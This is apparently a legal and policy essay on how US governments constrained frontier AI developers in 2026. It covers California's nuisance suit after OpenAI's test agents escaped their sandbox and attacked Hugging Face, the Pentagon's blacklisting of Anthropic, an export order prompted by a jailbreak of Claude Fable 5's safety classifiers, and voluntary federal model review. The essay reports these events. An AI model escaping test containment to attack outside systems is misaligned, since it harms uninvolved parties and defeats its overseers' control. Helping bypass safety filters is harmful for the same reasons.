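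Bonta has not publicly explained the choice. In his newsletter, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he said that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" and that he sued to hold it accountable. The most likely explanation is that SB 53 sets no standard for containing a model during testing, and that fines alone would not have established one.

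This makes the California case a partial substitution. The state had a civil statute, but it was weaker than the vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some cases of a model acting without a user's request reportable incidents and let the attorney general ask for court orders. Bonta is now asking a judge for roughly the kind of powers that the veto kept out of the statute. Still, an attorney general would probably have sued after an attack like this even with SB 1047 in force, perhaps using both that law and public nuisance law. The suit came two weeks after the November election, so seeking votes is a weaker explanation here than in Florida.

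General laws such as nuisance also offer a state protection from the Justice Department's task force, which targets state AI laws. Congress could remove this protection by passing a broad enough statute. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a federal law displacing state "requirements" for medical devices also barred injured patients' lawsuits, because a damages award shapes a company's behavior much as a regulation does.

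### Unsafe testing as a public nuisance

Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends beyond traditional subjects such as blocked roads and foul smoke. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law does not cover the sale of lawful products. California's courts have been more receptive to broader nuisance claims. In 2017 an appeals court there held paint companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier while knowing it was dangerous.

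Florida's nuisance claim has the same problem that worried the Oklahoma judges. Most of the harm it alleges was to people who chose to use ChatGPT, or to their children, and ordinary product liability law is meant to handle such injuries. The university shooting is an exception, but ChatGPT could have harmed those victims only through a criminal's decision to attack them.

Public nuisance doctrine suits California's complaint better than Florida's. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the state argues that people who depend on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments. Courts have long treated storing explosives near houses as a nuisance, even before any explosion, because the neighbours bear a risk they did not choose. A developer that runs hacking agents in an insecure sandbox is in much the same position. OpenAI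 can answer that it has since improved its safeguards and that an attack on one company is a private wrong, for which Hugging Face could sue. A judge will have to decide whether the continuing risk is large enough to interfere with the rights of the public as a whole, and courts have no established way to measure it.

### What each remedy can make a developer do

| | Prosecution | Damages and civil penalties | Order to end a nuisance |
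|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | A crime, usually with intent or recklessness, beyond reasonable doubt | Deception or harm, more likely than not | An unreasonable interference with a public right, more likely than not |
| What the developer must do | Pay a fine, and perhaps accept probation | Pay money | Change the practices that the judge names |
| Timing | After a crime | After a violation or harm | Possible before serious harm |

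Prosecution carries the most stigma and can threaten individual managers with prison, but a conviction comes with few instructions for the company. The utility PG&E was fined about $3.5 million for 84 deaths. When it pleaded guilty, it was already on federal probation for an earlier gas explosion, with a court-appointed monitor and a judge who set conditions on how it trimmed trees near power lines. When the five years of probation ended in 2022, the judge called the company a continuing menace to California. So a criminal court can supervise a company's safety work, but the supervision may fail even in an industry whose hazards engineers have understood for a century. A charge against OpenAI over the Florida shooting would most likely lead to stricter rules for reporting threatening users to the police, but it would do little about how the company contains its agents.

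Damages encourage a developer to prevent harms that are costly and easy to trace. The widow's suit, for example, has a known victim and a record of the conversations. If a model escapes during testing and does only minor damage, there is little to sue for, even if the same weakness could later allow a disaster. The losses from a catastrophe could exceed what any company can pay, so damages give a developer too little reason to guard against one. Civil penalties avoid part of this problem because they do not depend on the size of the loss.

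A nuisance order could deal with the testing itself. A judge could allow OpenAI to run models with their safeguards off only on machines with no physical connection to the internet, require staff to watch these tests around the clock, and appoint an outside expert to check compliance. OpenAI would face penalties for contempt if it disobeyed. Of the three, this is the closest to a safety regulation, but the judge would have to write it without a regulator's engineers, it would bind only OpenAI, and it may take years if OpenAI fights the case through trial and appeal.

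OpenAI made its largest known change so far without a court order. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company was preparing to go public and had just received the 15 states' letter, so fear of lawsuits may have contributed, along with the shock of the attack. But OpenAI set the terms of the slowdown and can end it at will, while ending an injunction would require a judge's permission.

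## Government purchasing as leverage: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A government that buys AI can write its demands into the contract, whereas Florida and California had to ask judges to order changes at OpenAI. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried this with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

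### How a buyer governs

A contract term works much like a rule for the company that signs it. The agency can check compliance, withhold payment or end the contract, usually without a new statute. A large order can also change what other customers can buy. In the mid-1980s, when few cars had airbags, the federal government ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with them, which gave Ford a reason to develop an option it could also sell to the public. Private buyers do not always follow the government's lead, as the Clipper chip showed. Exclusion is the harshest tool, because a supplier that loses government work may also lose private customers that sell to the government.

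The main limit on purchasing is that a company can decline the business. A contract condition changes its behaviour only if the contract is worth more to it than the cost of complying. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company later estimated that full exclusion would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue alone, mostly from other customers. Exclusion was therefore a much stronger threat than losing the contract.

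### Two limits on the use of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The terms for military users allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, using weapons that kill without a human decision). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the military used the model. The Pentagon had accepted the limits and given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

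In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

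The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a private company having a say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

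Michael had a reasonable point about exceptions, since a commander cannot wait for a supplier to approve one. But if the Pentagon wanted neither use, the two limits would have constrained it little. The harder disagreement was over the word "lawful", which covers anything Congress has not yet forbidden.

### The ultimatum and the two designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security and shut it out of some or all government contracting. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the interest of national defence, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

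Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes, which led to separate lawsuits.

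| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert a system | Among other things, "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
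| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on nearly every claim in August. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, which does not fit a company that openly insists on a contract term. The government's case rested on a four-page memo that Michael completed one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael provided it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Congress also required an explanation of why milder measures would not work, and Hegseth gave none.

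The main risk cited in the memo was that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not contradict, that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version first. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

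Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment, and should have given the company a chance to respond before acting. Hegseth and Trump had attacked its "arrogance" and politics in their announcements. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here". In April, according to news reports cited in the ruling, the National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos. These actions make it hard to believe that the officials involved thought the company was a saboteur.

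The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorised it. Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observes that the Pentagon used a supply chain law although it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

### The Washington ruling

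The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military decisions during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

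In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their reasoning that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority also cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

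The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for the company's views on AI safety. It also held that a hearing after the designation was enough. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March and rejected the company's response on 3 June.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage" and should mean something similarly deceptive. She warned that under the majority's reading, the supplier that replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

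The two courts were interpreting different statutes, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, but the courts disagree about motive. The majority is right that the military depends on whoever trains its models and that testing cannot reveal every flaw. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem Anthropic worked with the agency to fix. Dependence on a supplier's training is a good reason to change suppliers, but a much weaker reason to call the supplier a security threat. Every developer trains its models to refuse some things, so the majority's reading would let the Pentagon designate almost any of them.

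### The position in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop. On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

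For now the designation under the 2018 law stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its information systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling struck down the other designation, along with the president's government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private dealings. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). It has changed suppliers without getting Anthropic to accept the disputed term.

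### A penalty for refusing

The designation fits the substitution hypothesis poorly because no blocked rule came before it. The Pentagon wanted Claude for its own use, and Hegseth's January memo had already set the rule he wanted for its AI contracts. The two courts disagree about whether he was responding to Anthropic's refusal or to its criticism, but neither account suggests that he was making up for a law Congress had failed to pass, and officials complained about a company's "veto power" rather than a missing statute. The same administration used export controls against Anthropic that June, but that order concerned who could have access to its models, not how the Pentagon could use them.

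Anthropic has a better claim than the Pentagon to have been using a substitute for regulation. Amodei thought surveillance law had fallen behind the technology, and the company's contract imposed a limit he thought the law lacked. Relying on a contract also weakens Anthropic's position, because nobody elected Amodei and a supplier can change its terms whenever its managers change their minds. A statute on military and surveillance uses of AI would bind every supplier and every future defense secretary.

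In one respect, the government used purchasing as regulation. Lin held that it had acted as a sovereign rather than a customer, because it tried to control private companies' dealings with each other and to make an example of Anthropic. Its actions weakened the main limit on the government's power as a buyer, since a company is not really free to decline a contract if refusing can cost it billions of dollars in other business.

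The designation was a crude tool. Suppliers had no warning that refusing a contract term could make them a security risk, Anthropic got a hearing only after the designation, and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company reached far beyond the military systems that officials said they were protecting.

### Ordinary purchasing conditions

Most purchasing conditions are much milder. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the large language models that agencies buy. A model must give accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty. Its developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms gets time to fix the problem before the agency ends the contract and charges it for removing the model.

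The White House budget office issued guidance that December telling agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to obtain basic materials, including the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. Suppliers therefore know roughly what agencies expect, although the meaning of "partisan" is open to dispute.

This order fits the substitution hypothesis better than the designation does. The First Amendment would probably prevent Congress from requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral, but an agency has more freedom to choose what it buys. But the order's stated reason is that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private market. The administration chose that policy, so this is at most partial substitution.

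California also uses its purchasing power. It requires bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they sell and describe it on a fact sheet. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told officials to propose certifications in which AI suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. He also told them to review federal supply chain risk designations for themselves.

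| Condition | What it requires | Bearing on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, January 2026 | Permission for any lawful use | Removes developers' own limits, including those on autonomous weapons |
| Federal neutrality terms | Accuracy, political neutrality and basic documents | Almost none, though a model summary may include safety tests |
| Federal rules on high-impact uses, April 2025 | Agencies test a system before using it in important decisions about people, and keep human oversight | Some, but the rules exempt national security systems |
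| California | Disclosure, with certifications proposed | Little, since the main concerns are content, bias and civil rights |

None of these conditions requires a developer to show that it can contain a model during testing, although a failure to do so led to the attack on Hugging Face. An agency could ask for such evidence before signing a contract. But the riskiest tests may involve models that are not yet for sale, so the contract would have to cover how the developer runs its laboratory as well as the product the agency is buying.

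## Export controls as a model recall: Anthropic in June 2026

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk left the company free to sell Claude to most private customers. But on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export order that led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models for everyone worldwide. No federal statute gives an agency the power to recall an unsafe AI model, but the department achieved the effect of a recall by using export rules about foreigners.

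### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work and made Fable 5 available to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

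Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about it, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market.

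A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Herrera and Nolan describe a 90-minute deadline that came before the letter, but *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the letter. Anthropic took both models offline by 10 p.m. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans as well. Its older models stayed available.

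Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. President Trump refused British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The approved list included more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 remained, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using the models, since they could vet a list of organisations but not the general public. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

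### How a chatbot became an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through regulations and normally publishes a list of the items that need an export licence.

The bureau can avoid the list by sending an is-informed letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The Anthropic letter was far broader, since it covered every foreigner in the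 world.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the department some reason to worry about those services, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on that basis. The regulation's concern with certain countries' intelligence services does not obviously explain why civilians in other countries, such as Portugal, needed a licence.

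The order applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If an American company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to India. Permanent residents do not count as foreign under the rule, but people on temporary work visas do, and Anthropic employs some of them. The rule applies only when a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person, and the main legal dispute is whether letting someone use an AI model counts as a release.

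Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might have been trying to control.

| What is under control | Fit with export law | Whom the control reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that make up the model | Good, because a copy of the weights is a copy of the technology | Foreigners who receive or work with a copy, including staff |
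| Outputs, such as working attack code | Arguable | Foreign users who get those particular answers |
| Access, meaning any use of the running model | Weak | Every foreign user, whatever they ask |

The government's best legal argument covered Fable's weights, but restricting those would not have taken the model offline. The weights stay on the servers when customers use Fable, so the rule would have affected almost only Anthropic's foreign engineers. Outputs are a more promising target for restricting customers' access. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. That argument could cover an answer containing attack code, but it would not cover harmless answers such as a summary of a lease. To block every answer, the department had to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted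 to stop the dangerous ones.

Controlling access conflicts with the bureau's past advice. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. CM Trade Law (2026) reports that in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power today. The bureau's opinions support this reading, although legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

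The department could reply that access lets foreigners copy a model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's reply count as a release. It points out that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. This seems right, and it leaves the department with a case for limiting mass querying by suspected copiers, but not for banning all foreign use.

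Opinions differed on whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein thought the framework "facially plausible", while Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock also saw a possible First Amendment problem because of the earlier rulings that source code is speech. No judge ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the department lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

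### A "cyber weapon" or a routine code review

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter for thinking the models dangerous. The next day David Sacks, a Trump adviser, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case in a post reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration acted "reluctantly". Sacks argued that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

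Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem, in which the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known. After two weeks of review, the company added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

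Anthropic has better evidence than the government about what this jailbreak could do. The company has a great deal of money at stake, but it named the models in its tests, and anyone with the original report could repeat them. The government has published nothing comparable. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

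Officials may have worried more about future jailbreaks than about this one. Fable contains all of Mythos's abilities behind its filters, and even a bypass that exposes only harmless work shows that the filters can fail. Anthropic concedes that somebody will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking tasks, although thousands of hours of testing had not produced one. This fear is reasonable, but it applied equally on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Nobody had shown that other techniques would fail. Unless officials had secret evidence, they accepted roughly the same risk that they had refused 18 days earlier.

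The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no warning before Friday's demand that it saw Fable as a security threat. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was trivial, which officials could fairly take as a refusal. But if the deadline was 90 minutes, the company could not have trained and tested a new classifier, so its only practical choice was to withdraw Fable.

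Suspicion of Anthropic had been growing before Amazon called. The *Washington Post*, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials believed one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Press reports named it as SK Telecom, which denied this. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, and that officials did not mention Chinese access when they discussed the Fable jailbreak.

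### Why the government used export law

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration wanted Fable off the market for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were available. An official had told Axios that the government first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. If that is right, export controls substituted for both informal pressure, which had failed, and a civil power to order a recall, which no agency had.

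The lack of a rule was partly the administration's own choice. An executive order signed on 2 June had set up a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. In May 2025 the Commerce Department had announced the end of a Biden-era rule that put model weights on the export list, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". Congress had passed no licensing law, but the White House had not been asking for one. Just Security points out that a government unwilling to write broader safety rules may be left with only private, one-off orders.

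The main alternative explanation is that the government was hostile to Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company, and no other developer received such a letter, although other companies' models could reproduce the jailbreak's results. Sacks denied any connection with earlier quarrels. OpenAI's experience gives his denial some support, because the company was on much better terms with the White House but still limited the release of its next model that month at the government's request. The quarrel with Anthropic probably explains why the order was so harsh and sudden better than it explains why the government wanted to control such models.

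### The terms of the June 30 letter

The letter that ended the controls was based on Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. The company gave more detail in its own announcement, promising designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

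Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The full commitments remain undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is keeping them.

The bargain resembles the Clinton administration's 1996 offer to let software companies export their products in return for design changes that Congress had not ordered. The 2026 bargain also affected companies that had received no letter. At a House hearing in July, a member asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the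 models" (S&P Global, 2026).

### Fast, and badly aimed

Of the five features of a crude instrument, the order did well only on timing. It removed Fable from public use in under five hours, faster than a court or legislature can act, and nobody has reported an attack that used the jailbreak before then.

There was no standard that a developer could have known in advance. Officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no current model has. It is unclear what part experts played in the order. Kessler said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments are the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at the same centre later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, either the centre's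 assessment changed or the order did not depend on it.

Anthropic got no hearing before the order and could only negotiate afterward. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said that is-informed letters do not need such review. His answer addresses only one of Lutnick's two legal grounds. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two House members from each party had asked whether the department had followed the separate consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, which makes a poor decision harder to correct.

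The order fitted the risk poorly because it restricted access by citizenship, although a person of any nationality might use Fable to break into computers. It did not forbid Americans to use either model, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If the company had been able to verify citizenship, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital's security team could not. Developers now have a reason to collect proof of nationality, and a second order of this kind might leave all American users with access.

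The order mostly harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Business customers got no notice that the models would disappear, and Spencer Fane says the order disrupted their work. Security staff lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. The order also barred some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born and concludes that such a ban locks out most of their engineers. That conclusion is overstated, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents.

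Foreign governments and companies learned that the US government could cut off a product they relied on. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised it as free of borders, and a Japanese laboratory promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to the order. The advertising surely was, but the models must have been in development before it. It is too early to say how many customers have switched.

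The order did not cover the other models that could do what the jailbroken Fable had done, and it did not affect how laboratories train and test models before release. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test, with no foreign customer involved.

### Proposals for a statute

Almost everyone who criticised the order accepted that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed giving the government that power over models that outside assessors found to pose unacceptable risks, along with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic objected on 12 June that the government should act through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein asks Congress for meaningful standards and a defined process. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce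 Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, says that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

The Remote Access Security Act would not meet these demands. It would settle whether the bureau may control remote use, but a secret letter without a standard would be just as crude if the bureau had clear legal authority to send it. Mayer Brown suggests a modest improvement that needs no new law. The bureau could publish the technical features that concern it in a holding category that the regulations already provide for new technologies, so every developer would know which models are affected.

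The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June that would also displace some state laws, goes further. According to the Washington Examiner, developers would have to publish safety reports before releasing frontier models and undergo audits by organisations licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. The reports and audits would give officials better evidence than a phone call from one of the developer's investors, but would not give them the power to halt a release. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the draft and signed the House members' letter to Lutnick, has also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which provides for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI, according to its text from the U.S. House of Representatives.

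Any such law will need a way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The jailbreak Amazon found would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The companies have an interest in low scores, so a government that adopted the scale would need its own staff to score jailbreaks.

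The best argument for keeping something like the June order is speed, because a full hearing could take months while attackers use the model. A statute could let the government suspend a model for a few days without first proving its case, after which the order would lapse unless officials showed their evidence to an independent judge. Anthropic would still have lost Fable on the night of 12 June, but it would have known within a week or so what it had to disprove.

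## Voluntary federal review of new models

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models offline, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order disclaims any licensing of AI models, but officials were soon using the voluntary process to influence when OpenAI could release a model and to whom.

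### The order of 2 June

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well a model can hack. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The government and the developer also choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government's access period comes before the release to these partners, so the public could wait considerably longer than a month.

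The test measures only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that tended to escape from its test environment, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The most capable models tend to be good at many things, so the test may cover most of them anyway, but the order includes no check for the other dangers.

The order says that nothing in its section on new models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue officials who treated the review as compulsory. It also expressly preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. The export order against Anthropic therefore did not breach the text, though it was hard to reconcile with the spirit.

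The order threatens punishment only for hackers. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws.

### Why the review is voluntary

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), he postponed it because he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead.

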